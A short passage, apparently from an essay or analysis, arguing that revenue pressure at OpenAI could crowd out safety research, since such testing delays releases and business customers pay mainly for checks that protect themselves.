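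Safety work could suffer under a revenue target even if nobody intends to cut it. A team that spends six months looking for dangerous behaviour in a model may delay a release and bring in no measurable revenue. Business customers create some pressure to keep testing, because a bank that gives an agent access to its payment systems has good reason to ask how OpenAI tested it. But they have much less reason to pay for research into risks that would fall mainly on other people.
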